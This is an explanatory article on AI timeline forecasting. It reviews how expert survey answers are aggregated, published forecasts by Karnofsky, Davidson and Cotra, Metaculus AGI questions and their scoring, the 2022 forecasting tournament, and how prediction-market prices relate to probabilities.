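The geometric mean of the odds gives much more weight to extreme forecasts than a plain average does. In Adamczewski's example, one pair of forecasters gives 1 and 10 percent, and another gives 0.1 and 10 percent. The plain averages are almost the same, at 5.5 and 5.05 percent, even though the lower forecast is ten times smaller in the second pair. The geometric mean of the odds, converted back to a probability, falls from 3.2 to 1.0 percent.

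Whether that is an improvement depends on whether the extreme forecaster has good grounds for her confidence. Of the three forecasters above, the one who expects arrival soonest is 99.8 percent sure it will happen within 37 years, or odds of about 600 to 1. The other two give 76 and 30 percent. A plain average gives 68 percent, but the geometric mean of the odds gives 90 percent, so if she is overconfident, much of her error carries over into the group's estimate.

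The rule fails when anyone is certain. A probability of 0 gives odds of 0, which makes the product 0, so one such answer sets the group's forecast to 0 whatever hundreds of others think. A probability of 100 percent gives infinite odds and sets the forecast to 100 percent. If both answers occur, the result is undefined.

Survey respondents often give such answers. At least half of the people who gave a probability for FAOL within 10 years answered 0 percent. The fitted curves add to the problem because, for nearly every year, many of them are indistinguishable from 0 or 1. Computers can also distinguish much smaller differences from 0 than from 1, so a very high probability may be rounded to exactly 1 while an equally extreme low one stays above 0.

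One remedy, called winsorizing, is to limit how extreme an answer can be, for example by changing everything below 10 percent to 10 and everything above 90 percent to 90. Adamczewski rejects it for a headline result because the choice of limit is subjective and has a very large effect. He does use it to describe the plain average of the probabilities, which for both HLMI and FAOL gives roughly the same forecast as the geometric mean of odds with limits of about 10 and 90 percent. He considers those limits severe because the survey asked people for their 10 and 90 percent dates.

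He uses the median for his own estimate but has very low confidence that it is better than the average. He chose it for convenience, because it works in both directions, which does not show that the median forecaster is more accurate.

### How much the respondents disagree

A combined probability of 50 percent can come from people who are all unsure, or from a group that is half convinced and half dismissive. For FAOL, the answers are closer to the second. Adamczewski found that for 2040 and 2060, most individual curves gave very low probabilities, and a minority of high ones pulled up the average. For 2080 and 2100, the probabilities formed one large cluster near 0 percent and another near 100 percent. The combined 50 percent date of 2116 comes soon after, so probably few respondents would themselves put the odds near 50 percent for that year. He found that opinion on HLMI was also skewed,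 but never so sharply split.

The published graphs make this disagreement easy to miss. They show a narrow 95 percent confidence band around the average curve. The researchers calculated this band by bootstrapping, which means repeatedly resampling the answers and recalculating the average. The band shows how precisely the survey measured the average opinion. It was narrower in 2023 than in 2022 because the sample was larger, and Grace and colleagues warn that this does not mean respondents' views had converged. A band containing 95 percent of the individual curves would cover almost the entire graph, so Adamczewski shows only the middle half of them.

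Respondents may underestimate how much they disagree. Grace and colleagues asked 671 of them how much they thought they disagreed with the typical AI researcher about when HLMI would exist. Only 10 percent answered "a lot", while 46 percent chose "a moderate amount" and 44 percent "not much". Yet among those asked for the chance of HLMI within 40 years, the median answer was 50 percent, and about three in ten answered either 10 percent or less, or 95 percent or more. Some of these people presumably thought the typical researcher agreed with them, unless they considered a difference of 40 points moderate.

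### One date from both questions

Adamczewski proposes a single estimate from the 2023 survey that includes the answers on both HLMI and FAOL. It uses his flexible curves and the median rule. His table compares it with the results of the original method, which averages gamma curves for each question separately:

| Method and question | 20 percent date | 50 percent date | 80 percent date |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
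| Average of gamma curves, HLMI only | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| Average of gamma curves, FAOL only | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
| Median of flexible curves, both questions | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

Depending on the analysis, the same survey therefore supports either a 50 percent chance by 2047 or a 20 percent chance by 2048. The middle half of forecasts around his estimate runs from 1 to 60 percent for 2048 and from 25 to 100 percent for 2103.

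The new 80 percent date is seven years earlier than the one for HLMI alone. Adding the FAOL answers cannot have caused this, since they are later, and the type of curve has little effect. The median rule must be the cause, because it stops the most doubtful respondents from pushing back the later dates in the forecast. The original method puts the 80 percent date for FAOL in 2843, about 820 years after the survey. Nobody should take that year literally, but it shows how late a date an average of curves can produce when a large minority of respondents is very doubtful.

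The table also lists the original 50 percent date for FAOL as 2110, whereas Grace and colleagues give 2116. Adamczewski quotes 2116 elsewhere and does not explain the difference. Minor changes in code or data cleaning could account for it, as they did for the 2022 date for HLMI. The curve is so flat that six years probably correspond to a difference in probability of less than three percentage points.

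Adamczewski favors combining the two questions partly because he thinks most readers will remember a single result whatever the researchers do, and that publishing two lets people choose the one that suits them. He also regards the questions as two versions of the same one. Grace and colleagues already combine answers from people who gave years with answers from people who gave probabilities, even though the two sets of answers differ greatly. Adamczewski argues that anyone who objects to combining unlike answers should object to this practice too.

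The comparison is not quite fair. A year paired with a probability means the same thing whether the researcher supplies the year or the probability, but nobody has established that respondents took HLMI and FAOL to be the same event. If they had different events in mind, 2073 is not a forecast of either one. The combined date also mixes HLMI answers, which are conditional on science continuing undisrupted, with FAOL answers, which are not.

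The date also depends on how the two questions are weighted. More than twice as many people answered the HLMI question as the FAOL question, but Adamczewski gave the two equal weight by resampling the FAOL answers. Counting each person once would have given HLMI 69 percent of the weight and made the date earlier. Equal weights assume that both questions deserve equal trust. If the examples misled the FAOL group, or the HLMI group read "task" too narrowly, the better estimate would lie closer to the other group's answers.

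He acknowledges that some people would say expert opinion is undefined or unstable when it depends this much on wording. He replies that useful results require some aggregation, and that the separate results should remain available. He is only moderately confident that combining the questions is an improvement, but very confident about showing the range of responses.

Giving both dates with their definitions seems safer where there is room. Adamczewski's shortest suggested summary is that experts think full automation is "most likely to become feasible between 2048 and 2103", but that range runs from the 20 percent date to the 80 percent date, which leaves a 40 percent chance that the event falls outside it.

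### The forecast published in 2026

AI Impacts ran its fourth survey in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026. Portfolio reports that the researchers emailed invitations to 19,874 addresses of people who had published in six leading AI venues in 2023. They received 2,052 responses, a rate of 10 percent, and kept 1,580 after removing people invited by mistake. AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* calls this the largest survey of AI researchers at the time, although the same page lists 2,778 respondents for 2023.

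The HLMI date moved from 2047 to 2042 and the FAOL date from 2116 to 2098. Portfolio describes the change in HLMI since 2016 as a fall from 45 years to 18. The expected wait shrank by 27 years, but eight of those years had passed between the surveys, so the date moved by 19. Elapsed time made up a larger share of the change in 2022, when AI Impacts described the timeline as about eight years shorter than in 2016, although the date had moved by only two years, from 2061 to 2059.

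A reader in late 2026 who hears "18 years" may therefore count forward to 2044 instead of 2042. More importantly, the respondents answered 21 months before publication, so they could not account for anything that happened afterward.

The sample may also make the dates later than they would be for the whole field. According to Portfolio, the researchers think people at leading AI companies are probably underrepresented, because those companies publish less and less in the venues from which the survey recruits. If people there expect faster progress than other researchers do, a more representative sample would have given an earlier date.

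## Forecasters who state their own probabilities, 2016 to 2023

Few respondents in the AI surveys had thought much about when advanced AI would arrive, but over the same years a handful of people spent months at a time on the question. Several worked at Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), a funder that had to decide how much to spend on reducing risks from advanced AI. They published probabilities for specific years, along with the assumptions and reasoning behind each number.

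### At least 10 percent within 20 years

In *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2016), Holden Karnofsky, who led Open Philanthropy, gave transformative AI at least a 10 percent chance of arriving within 20 years. He counted AI as transformative if it could do, unaided and at similar cost, the tasks that made up most full-time jobs in 2016. He also counted AI that could work as a scientist and develop some other technology with effects on the scale of the industrial revolution. He thought transformative AI was mostly an easier target than AGI, because AI could transform the world while still lacking many human abilities.

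He also stated how firmly he held the number. He was fairly confident that the most thorough investigation possible would yield a probability of at least 10 percent, and highly confident that it would yield at least 1 percent. Readers can't tell from a credence of 10 percent alone whether another month of research might halve it.

Karnofsky looked at expert surveys but thought most respondents had answered off the cuff. He gave more weight to long conversations with three AI researchers, Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and Jacob Steinhardt, about which problems remained unsolved and how hard they looked. He acknowledged that the three were his friends and not a representative sample, and that he could not expect undocumented conversations to convince outsiders.

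Karnofsky gave no median and did not need one, because Open Philanthropy mainly needed to know whether transformative AI had a real chance of arriving soon. It was willing to back projects that would probably fail, as long as success would matter enough. Karnofsky wrote that AI risk would probably have been a focus area anyway, but that the 10 percent figure was important for giving it such high priority.

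A median could easily have misled the organisation. With a constant hazard, a 10 percent chance within 20 years means about 0.5 percent a year and a median in the late 2140s. Someone who heard only that date would see no reason to hurry. Two forecasters could also share a median of 2060 but give probabilities of 2 percent and 20 percent by 2036, and that difference would matter far more than the median to a funder deciding what to do in 2016.

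To answer the objection that people can attach 10 percent to almost any speculative event they can't rule out, Karnofsky named events he thought less likely. He saw at most a 5 percent chance that meat grown from stem cells would compete with ordinary meat within the same 20 years.

Coefficient Giving's *What Open Philanthropy Means by “Transformative AI”* restates the forecast as a probability of at least 10 percent that transformative AI will be developed by 2036. A footnote from Open Philanthropy adds that developments in AI need only have more or less "locked in" a transformative impact by then, even if the effects have not yet appeared. An economy that still looked normal in 2036 would therefore not show whether the event had happened.

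### Counting failed attempts

Tom Davidson (2021), also at Open Philanthropy, asked in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* what probability someone who knows almost nothing about how AI works should give AGI. He chose 2036 as his main date so that readers could compare his result with Karnofsky's, but he forecast a different event. Open Philanthropy's *Report on Semi-informative Priors for AI timelines* defines AGI as programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, for no more money.

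He treated AI research as a series of trials that had all failed since the field began in 1956. The forecaster chooses a probability p that the first trial would have succeeded, then lowers the estimate after every failure. In the simplest version, the chance that the next trial succeeds after n failures is

1 / (n + 1/p)

If p is one half, this is the rule of succession, which the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace proposed for estimating the chance of an event from its past record. For AI the rule gives absurd results. With one trial a year, a forecaster using it in 1956 would have given AGI a 50 percent chance of arriving within one year and a 91 percent chance within ten. Davidson therefore looked for a much lower first-trial probability.

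Suppose p is 1 in 300. By the end of 2021, 65 yearly trials had failed, so the chance for 2022 was 1 in 365. Epoch AI's *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”*, from a research group that studies trends in AI, explains how to get from there to 2036: multiply together the chances of failure in each year and subtract the result from one. Most of the terms cancel:

1 − (364/365 × 365/366 × … × 378/379) = 1 − 364/379 = 4.0 percent

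The answer is 8.4 percent if p is 1 in 100, and 1.4 percent if p is 1 in 1,000. The value of p has to come from judgement, for example about how often other ambitious research programmes have succeeded.

The estimate also depends on how a trial is defined. Davidson also considered counting a trial each time the total researcher-years spent on AI grew by 1 percent. If that total grew by 10 percent in a year, the year would contain nearly ten trials, so periods of rapid growth count for more. Another version bases trials on the computation used to develop AI. Davidson's central estimate was about 8 percent by 2036, and other plausible choices gave estimates from 1 to 18 percent.

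In a review of published forecasts, Epoch AI reports that the same approach gives 11 percent by 2050 and 20 percent by 2100, which puts the median after 2100. These figures are best used as a starting point, because Davidson deliberately left out nearly all the evidence about AI systems. In the yearly version with p set at 1 in 300, four more years without AGI would lower the annual chance from 1 in 365 to 1 in 369, however much AI had progressed in those years. By 2023 Davidson was working on a very different model, which extended one by his colleague Ajeya Cotra.

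### From computation to a year

Cotra's 2020 report, *Forecasting Transformative AI From Biological Anchors*, uses much more information. In *Forecasting Transformative AI*, a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, her working definition of transformative AI was software that makes the economy grow ten times faster, doubling every two and a half years instead of every 25.

Cotra began by estimating how much computation it would take to train such a system, using several biological quantities as "anchors". One was the computation a human brain performs over a lifetime, and another was all the computation evolution needed to produce that brain. For others, she started from the size of the brain or the genome and estimated how much training a model of similar size would need. According to Epoch AI, the estimates run from about 10^24 operations at the low end of the lifetime anchor to 10^52 at the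 high end of the evolution anchor. She weighted the anchors by how plausible she found them and combined them into a single probability distribution for the computation required.

She then projected how much computation a developer could afford in each future year, based on how much developers would spend, how quickly computation would get cheaper and how quickly better algorithms would reduce the amount needed. The probability for a given year is the share of the first distribution that falls at or below the amount developers could afford by then.

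A simplified example with invented numbers shows how this produces a curve. Suppose the requirement is 10^28 operations with 20 percent probability, 10^34 with 50 percent and 10^41 with 30 percent. If developers could afford 10^23 in 2020 and that amount grew tenfold every two years, they would reach the three requirements in 2030, 2042 and 2056. The forecast would then be 20 percent by 2030, 70 percent by 2042 and 100 percent by 2056. Cotra spread each anchor over a wide range of amounts, so her curve rises smoothly instead of in steps.

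Her curve reached 8 percent by 2030, 47 percent by 2050 and 78 percent by 2100, with a median of 2052. The Astral Codex Ten blog post *Biological Anchors* described the same curve by its dates: 10 percent by 2031 and 50 percent by 2052.

Strictly speaking, the curve gives the probability that the necessary computation will be affordable. Someone still has to build the system, and Cotra did not try to model events that might halt normal AI research. A reader who expects strict regulation or a major war would therefore give a lower probability for each year.

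Cotra's model is now six years old, and its median looks late to most people who follow the subject. Astral Codex Ten's 2026 retrospective, *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, traces most of the error to her assumption that better algorithms would make training about 30 percent more efficient each year. Later estimates by Epoch AI put the gain at about 200 percent. Cotra wrote in her report that she had spent less time on this input than on any other main part of the model. Together with smaller errors in the same direction, it led her to expect effective computation (the amount of computation combined with the efficiency of its use) to grow 3.6-fold a year instead of 10.7-fold.

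The growth rate has a large effect on the date because growth compounds. Going from the 10^23 operations that trained GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, to a requirement of 10^35 would take about 22 years at the slower rate and 12 at the faster one. The choice of anchors mattered less, though it attracted much of the criticism. Astral Codex Ten reports that keeping only the most plausible anchor barely changes the results, since the highest and lowest anchors roughly cancel out.

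Davidson's 2023 version of the model added the possibility that AI would speed up AI research, which moved the median from 2053 to 2043. In 2025 John Crox put Epoch AI's newer growth figures into Davidson's model and got 2030. That result is close to what many forecasters now believe, but their agreement is weak evidence for it because they have seen much the same data.

Cotra's curve was also too narrow. According to Astral Codex Ten, it gave AGI less than a 10 percent chance of arriving as early as forecasters' current median. One cause, as Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research had pointed out, was that the model used single values for inputs such as algorithmic progress when it should have used ranges. Using a range for algorithmic progress would have put more probability on early dates even if Cotra's best guess had stayed the same.

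### Three points from Karnofsky

In 2021 Karnofsky drew on these reports and others to put his own probability of transformative AI at more than 10 percent by 2036, about 50 percent by 2060 and about two thirds by 2100. *Where AI forecasting stands today*, a post on his blog Cold Takes, sets out the approaches behind these numbers. For 2036, he read the expert survey as implying about 20 percent, while Cotra's model gave about 17 percent and Davidson's estimate was 8 percent.

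Karnofsky's probability for 2036 seems not to have changed between 2016 and 2021, although only 15 of the original 20 years remained. A forecaster who started at exactly 10 percent, assumed a constant hazard, and learned only that five years had passed without transformative AI should have lowered the figure to 7.6 percent. Staying at 10 percent therefore meant becoming slightly more confident that transformative AI would arrive by 2036. Both of Karnofsky's figures were minimums, however, so the actual change could have been larger or smaller.

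Karnofsky gave probabilities for only three years, so others have to estimate the rest of the curve. Epoch AI fitted a gamma curve to his figures for 2060 and 2100 and ignored the one for 2036. In its table, his probability reaches 10 percent in 2024 and 24 percent by 2030. That is technically compatible with "more than 10 percent by 2036", but it would be strange for someone with that belief to describe it that way.

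Karnofsky's probability rises only from 50 percent to about 67 percent over the last 40 years of his forecast, more slowly than it would under a constant hazard. A gamma curve can match that slow rise only if its hazard is highest at the beginning, so the fitted curve puts a lot of probability on the first few years. Epoch AI warns that the fit probably misses important aspects of what he believed.

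Convergence Analysis' *Timelines to Transformative AI*, a 2024 survey of forecasts, found no newer public estimates from Karnofsky. Citations of his three probabilities should therefore include their date, since he gave them before ChatGPT and the systems that followed.

### Checking Cotra's 2022 curve

When Cotra finished the biological-anchors report, its results were close to her personal view, although she says she would have given "meaningfully different numbers" on different days and with different framings. Cotra (2022), in *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines*, moved her median from about 2050 to about 2040. She put the probability of transformative AI at about 15 percent by 2030, 35 percent by 2036, 50 percent by 2040 and 60 percent by 2050.

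The most important reason was that she changed the event she was forecasting. In 2020 it was AI that could do almost everything a remote worker can, especially in science. By 2022 she thought it would be enough for AI to automate most of the work of AI research, since the resulting systems could then automate science. If the field needed ten more years to build an AI scientist, and automated researchers made it ten times faster, it would need only one year. Some of the ten-year shift in her median therefore came from choosing a less demanding event rather than from expecting faster progress towards the original one.

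Her four probabilities rise over time, so they are coherent. Converting them to hazard rates shows what they imply about each period:

| Period | Probability added | Chance in the period if it has not happened before | Hazard per year |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2022 to 2030 | 15 points | 15% | 2.0% |
| 2030 to 2036 | 20 points | 24% | 4.5% |
| 2036 to 2040 | 15 points | 23% | 6.6% |
| 2040 to 2050 | 10 points | 20% | 2.2% |

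The hazard for 2036 to 2040 is the natural logarithm of 0.65/0.50, divided by four years. It is about three times the hazard for the following decade, which is not obvious from the four cumulative percentages.

Several readers discussed the peak in the comments. One called the fall after 2040 "surprisingly steep". If transformative AI had not arrived by 2040, he expected to give it much more than a 20 percent chance of arriving within the following ten years. Another reader thought 23 percent was already high for the four years before 2040.

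Cotra replied that a short period of high risk followed by a longer, calmer one might be reasonable. Developers were rapidly increasing their spending on training large models, which was easy because they had started from a low level. If this did not produce transformative AI, they would be spending tens of billions of dollars by the 2040s or 2050s and would struggle to keep raising the amount. Progress would then slow, and the probability of transformative AI would grow more slowly too. She was not sure exactly how this would work out.

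The reader agreed that spending growth would slow at some point, but correctly replied that her numbers made sense only if she was fairly sure it would happen around 2040. If the hazard stays at 6.6 percent until the slowdown and then drops to 2.2, and the slowdown is equally likely to come in 2040, 2045 or 2050, the chance of arrival between 2040 and 2050, given none before, rises from 20 percent to 35. Her figure for 2050 rises from 60 percent to 67. Uncertainty about the date of the slowdown makes the drop in the hazard more gradual, and if the slowdown might also come before 2040, the earlier peak shrinks as well.

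Cotra also wrote in the post that her probability reached 10 percent by about 2026, which leaves five points for the next four years and 20 for the six after that. The hazard would then be irregular, falling from 2.6 percent a year to 1.4 before jumping to 4.5. One reader suggested moving the 10 percent date to 2027 or 2028. Cotra agreed that 10 percent by 2026 looked a bit too high, but said that such intuitions were likely to change from day to day.

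Two commenters gave reasons not to smooth the numbers. One thought an early bump could make sense if growth in computation was about to reach its limit, and the other worried that adjusting the figure would lose a real intuition about 2026. The check shows a forecaster what her numbers imply, so that she can defend the shape or change it, but it can't show whether the numbers should be smoothed.

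These figures no longer describe Cotra's view. Her 2022 curve implies that if transformative AI has not arrived by the end of 2026, it has less than a 6 percent chance of arriving by 2030. In Planned Obsolescence's *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (early 2026), she gave AI a 10 percent chance of fully automating AI research by the end of that year, and thought this much more likely within the next three to five years. Full automation of AI research is at least as high a bar as the one she described in 2022.

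### Three medians for one event

Forecasters often appear to disagree because they are answering different questions, but in 2023 three of them answered the same one. In *AI Timelines*, Habryka asked Cotra, Ege Erdil of Epoch AI and Daniel Kokotajlo, who was then at OpenAI, when AI would be able to replace 99 percent of the jobs that people then did fully remotely. Kokotajlo's median was 4 years away (about 2027), Cotra's was 13 (about 2036) and Erdil's was 40 (about 2063). They also drew their probability distributions, which Habryka warned were very rough, especially at the early and late ends.

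Each forecaster had spent at least hundreds of hours on the subject, so lack of thought does not explain why their forecasts differed. Kokotajlo started from a model like Cotra's, in which the main question is how much computation AGI requires, but his estimate of that amount was considerably lower than hers. He also thought AGI would more likely than not arrive while developers could still scale up quickly by buying more of the available chips. Cotra thought a later arrival was more likely, once further growth depended on expanding chip production, so her probability was spread over more years.

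She also gave more weight to the difficulty of making things work in practice. Useful products based on language models had appeared about two years later than she expected. Kokotajlo conceded that he had underestimated such delays, but thought they would add only a few years.

Erdil's disagreement was about the models. He gave a 50 percent chance that in 30 years he would think Davidson's 2023 model had captured all or most of what mattered. He said he would more or less agree with Cotra on the remote jobs question if he assumed that models of this kind were right. If they were wrong, he saw no other clear path to AGI and would expect it to take much longer.

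Erdil's median of 40 years therefore combines two very different forecasts. Assuming a constant hazard, Cotra's 13-year median implies an 88 percent probability within 40 years. For Erdil's overall probability to be 50 percent by then, with equal weight on the models being right or wrong, he must give only about 12 percent if they are wrong. If that second forecast also has a constant hazard, his overall probability for 2036 is roughly 27 percent, compared with Cotra's 50. Their views look much closer as probabilities for 2036 than as medians 27 years apart.

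All three medians record past views. Kokotajlo has changed his several times, and AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports a move from late 2029 to mid-2028 for a narrower milestone, an automated coder. Cotra's 2026 post gives no new date for remote jobs, though it describes much faster progress than she had expected weeks earlier. A reader commenting later under *AI Timelines* judged that AI had advanced substantially faster than in the scenario Erdil sketched for his median, but this does not show how far Erdil has moved his own date.

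## Forecasting platforms, tournaments and markets since 2020

Cotra and Kokotajlo published new numbers after rethinking their old ones. Metaculus, a website where volunteers forecast events of all kinds, displays a date for AGI that can change daily. Its users can revise their forecasts at any time, and the site scores them once its administrators declare the outcome.

### Drawing the whole curve

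On Metaculus questions about dates, forecasters draw a probability distribution on a chart instead of typing in a year or a percentage. They can combine up to five bell-shaped curves with different weights, for example by putting most of the weight on a narrow curve around 2030 and the rest on a broad one around 2060. The chart can also show the cumulative curve, so before submitting, forecasters can check the probability they have given to the event happening by any year, which respondents to the AI surveys could not do.

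If a question has an open upper bound, a forecaster can leave some probability for dates after the last one on the chart. The charts for the site's two main AGI questions end around the start of 2200, so this remaining probability covers both later dates and the possibility that AGI never arrives. In the summer of 2025, the combined forecasts put only about 1.5 percent there. Most of these forecasters did not use the option to express doubt that AGI will ever arrive, but people who doubt it may be less likely to take part.

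Metaculus combines the forecasts by taking their median, with more weight on recent ones. It displays the combined curve's median date, usually with the 25 and 75 percent dates in brackets. The site hides this result for a while after a question opens, so that early forecasts don't influence later ones. After that anyone can see it, and Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* acknowledges that a user could get decent scores just by copying it. The 1,800 or so people forecasting on each AGI question are therefore not all judging independently.

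### Two questions, eight tests

The easier question is *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised, tested, and publicly announced?* (2020), by a user listed as Anthony. An early version, Metaculus' *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised, tested*, had AGI in its title. The harder question, Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised, tested* (2020), opened seven months later. Manifold, a prediction market that uses play money, reproduces its criteria in *When will the first general AI system be devised, tested*. Each question requires one system to pass four tests:

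| "Weakly general AI" | "First general AI system" |
| --- | --- |
| A Turing test of the kind that would win the Loebner Silver Prize, an award for chatbots | A two-hour Turing test with text, images and audio, in which the judges try hard to expose the machine |
| 90 percent on Winograd schemas, sentences with a pronoun that only common sense can interpret | At least 75 percent in every subject of a broad question set, and 90 percent on average |
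| A score at the 75th percentile on the mathematics section of the SAT, a US college entrance exam | 90 percent on interview-level programming problems at the first attempt |
| All 24 rooms of the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge*, after less than 100 hours of play | Assembling a detailed model car from written instructions, using robotic hardware |

The system must also be unified enough, for example, to explain its reasoning on one of the problems, so a combination of four specialised programs wouldn't qualify. Either a demonstration or a credible statement by the developers settles the question. If people dispute the result, the question's author and two AI experts he chooses vote on it.

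Neither event is AGI in the usual sense. A system could pass all four of the easier tests without being able to do an office job, and one that could do every office job would fail the harder set if it could not build the car.

In February, Blockchain.News' *Metacalculus Bet Update* (2026) relayed a claim by Ethan Mollick, who studies AI at the Wharton business school, that AI had met three of the four easier criteria, all but the Atari game. But the question requires one system to meet all four, and Mollick credited the Turing test to GPT-4.5, the Winograd schemas to GPT-3 and the SAT to GPT-4.

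### Why the date moves later

The displayed medians moved in both directions during 2025 and 2026. The brackets give the 25 and 75 percent dates where they are available:

| Date of reading | Weakly general AI | First general AI system |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 18 July 2025 | 2 May 2027 (December 2025 to May 2030) | |
| 9 August 2025 | | July 2032 (November 2027 to December 2041) |
| Late 2025 | 17 October 2027 | June 2033 (October 2028 to June 2045) |
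| 20 June 2026 | 23 June 2028 (November 2026 to March 2032) | |
| Second half of 2026, exact day uncertain | 3 September 2027 (September 2026 to November 2029) | 8 November 2030 (March 2028 to October 2036) |

Between July 2025 and June 2026, the forecast date for weakly general AI on Metaculus moved almost fourteen months later. Because eleven months passed in that time, the expected wait grew only from about 21 months to 24, which suggests a smaller loss of confidence in AI than the change in date does.

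The forecasters had probably become more optimistic about how soon such a system would appear. Their July 2025 curve gave a 25 percent chance by late December 2025 and 50 percent by May 2027. Linear interpolation between those points gives about 34 percent by 20 June 2026. If they had updated the curve only because no such system had appeared by then, the median would have moved to the first half of 2029. The displayed median was June 2028, so they had presumably moved it earlier in response to other news. This reading is rough because the group of forecasters changes and some of them rarely update.

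The tests can also delay the date, even if AI improves a lot. The event happens only when somebody publicly shows or claims that one system meets every criterion, and a company with a much better coding model gains little by teaching it an old Atari game.

Metaculus's latest forecast gave a date almost ten months earlier than its June forecast. Over a longer period, the site's median date for AGI moved much further, from about 2070 in 2020 to about 2033 in early 2026, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review published in April by the research organisation RAND.

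### What a score can and cannot do

A scoring rule turns a forecast and an outcome into a number. The rule is proper if forecasters get their best average score by stating the probability they believe.

The obvious scoring rule, which awards forecasters the probability they gave to whatever happened, is not proper because it can reward them for lying. A forecaster who believes AGI has a 40 percent chance of arriving by 2040 expects 0.4 × 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.52 points if she says 40 percent, but 0.60 points if she says 0 percent.

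Metaculus bases its scores on the natural logarithm of that probability instead. All the results are negative, and numbers closer to zero are better:

| What she says | Score if AGI arrives by 2040 | Score if it does not | Average she expects |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20 percent | −1.61 | −0.22 | −0.78 |
| 40 percent | −0.92 | −0.51 | −0.67 |
| 60 percent | −0.51 | −0.92 | −0.75 |

For a question about a date, the site bases a forecaster's score on the logarithm of the height of her probability curve at the date when the event happens. She scores higher if she concentrated her probability around that date, and her expected score is highest when she reports what she actually believes.

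A correct forecast of AGI earns very few points on Metaculus, however. The site averages scores over the whole scheduled life of a question and counts zero for any time left after an early outcome. It has to do this to keep the scoring rule proper, so that users score best by reporting what they believe. Otherwise, on a question such as whether a new person will land on the Moon before 2030, users could gain by forecasting nearly 100 percent at first, when only a "yes" can settle it, and lowering their forecasts near the end. The weakly general AI question runs until 2200, so if the event happened in September 2027, only about 4 percent of the question's scheduled life would have passed. The site caps its main score for such questions at 183 points, so even the best possible forecast, held from the first day, would earn fewer than eight, compared with a typical score of 14 on questions with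 a range of answers.

Proper scoring rules also don't motivate people to work at a forecast. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday* reports that the bloggers Zvi Mowshowitz and Ross Rheingans-Yoo accepted that Metaculus's points system rewarded honest probabilities, but complained that it gave poor incentives about whether to forecast and how much effort to spend. Metaculus has since replaced that system, but a user who wants a good record is still better off spending time on next month's election than on AGI.

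Forecasters have an incentive to report their true probabilities only if the reward is worth the same to them whatever happens. Suppose a forecaster betting money gives AGI a 40 percent chance, but thinks a dollar will be worth half as much to her if it arrives, because everybody will be rich. She should then count the 40 percent as 20 when she weighs it against the 60 percent chance that AGI doesn't arrive. She would take either side of the bet at a price of 20/(20 + 60), or 25 cents on the dollar. If she thinks money will be worth a tenth as much, the price falls to about 6 cents. If she expects to be dead once AGI arrives, she would not bet on it at any price, however likely she thinks it is.

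### Experts and superforecasters in 2022

The Forecasting Research Institute, which later set up the expert panel of 2025 and 2026, tried to improve long-range forecasts through debate in its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022. Superforecasters and experts on risks from AI, nuclear weapons and biology first made forecasts alone, then debated in teams and could revise their numbers.

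The tournament used a fixed-year question on AGI: how likely was it that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm that AGI existed by 2030, 2050 and 2100? This replaced a list of tests with one person's judgement, although Bostrom would be 127 in 2100. The median answers were:

| Group | People answering | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Superforecasters | 27 to 32 | 1% | 20.5% | 74.8% |
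| All experts | 12 to 15 | 3% | 45.5% | 85% |
| AI experts only | 5 | 9% | 46% | 87% |

Interpolating between the answers puts the 50 percent date in the 2070s for the superforecasters and the mid-2050s for the experts, a gap of about twenty years, even though both groups thought AGI likely this century. Five AI experts are too few to represent the field, and all participants stopped updating their forecasts a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

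The year 2030 will provide an early check but probably not a decisive one, because only the surprising outcome would clearly separate the groups' scores. If Bostrom has made no affirmation by then, a forecast of 1 percent gets a logarithmic score of −0.01 and a forecast of 9 percent gets −0.09. If he has made one, the scores are −4.6 and −2.4.

Sarma and colleagues note that the superforecasters and experts still disagreed substantially about AI risk after months of structured discussion. At the end, the median AI expert put the chance of AI causing human extinction by 2100 at 3 percent, while the median superforecaster put it at 0.38 percent. The gap is partly due to timing, since the superforecasters more than quadrupled their figure when told to assume that AGI or transformative AI would arrive by 2070.

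In a follow-up project, people who were worried about AI and people who were not each spent between 25 and 100 hours on their disagreement. Although they learned to summarise each other's arguments well, their probabilities of an AI catastrophe by 2100 remained 22.7 percentage points apart. The researchers expected that learning the answer to one of the most informative questions due to be resolved by 2030 would narrow the gap by only about 1.2 points. The two groups mainly disagreed about what would happen after 2030, so evidence from the next few years may not resolve much of their disagreement.

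### Contracts that pay before a given year

A prediction market lets people bet on future events. A typical contract pays a dollar if an event happens before a stated year and nothing otherwise. People often read a price of 40 cents as a 40 percent chance, which works tolerably well for an election a month away.

For a distant event, a trader also has to consider what else she could do with her money. Suppose safe bonds pay 4 percent a year and the exchange pays no interest. At the start of 2027, a dollar due at the end of 2040 is worth 58 cents. The forecaster who gives AGI a 40 percent chance by then would pay at most 23 cents for the contract, and at most 35 cents for the opposite contract, which pays if AGI has not arrived. If the two together cost a dollar, she won't trade when the first costs between 23 and 65 cents, so her opinion has no influence on the price within that range. If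 the contracts had only a year to run, the range would be 38 to 42 cents.

Sarma and colleagues point to this problem of tied-up capital and add two others. A rich trader can move the price in a market where few people trade, and people with a stake in AI companies may want to. Exchanges also need an event that a judge can verify, which is usually narrower than AGI. For the same reason, Metaculus asked whether OpenAI would claim within 30 days of releasing GPT-5 that the model was AGI. The answer was no, but it depended on OpenAI's publicity as well as on the model.

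### One opinion, several numbers

The forecaster in the earlier example assumes a constant hazard and a 40 percent probability by the end of 2040. A survey question about 2040 would record 40 percent. A platform that displays medians would show the end of 2045, and a market that displays the average year would show 2054. On the exchange described above, she would bid 23 cents. A journalist who collected these four numbers might conclude that experts disagreed sharply, although all four come from the same forecast.

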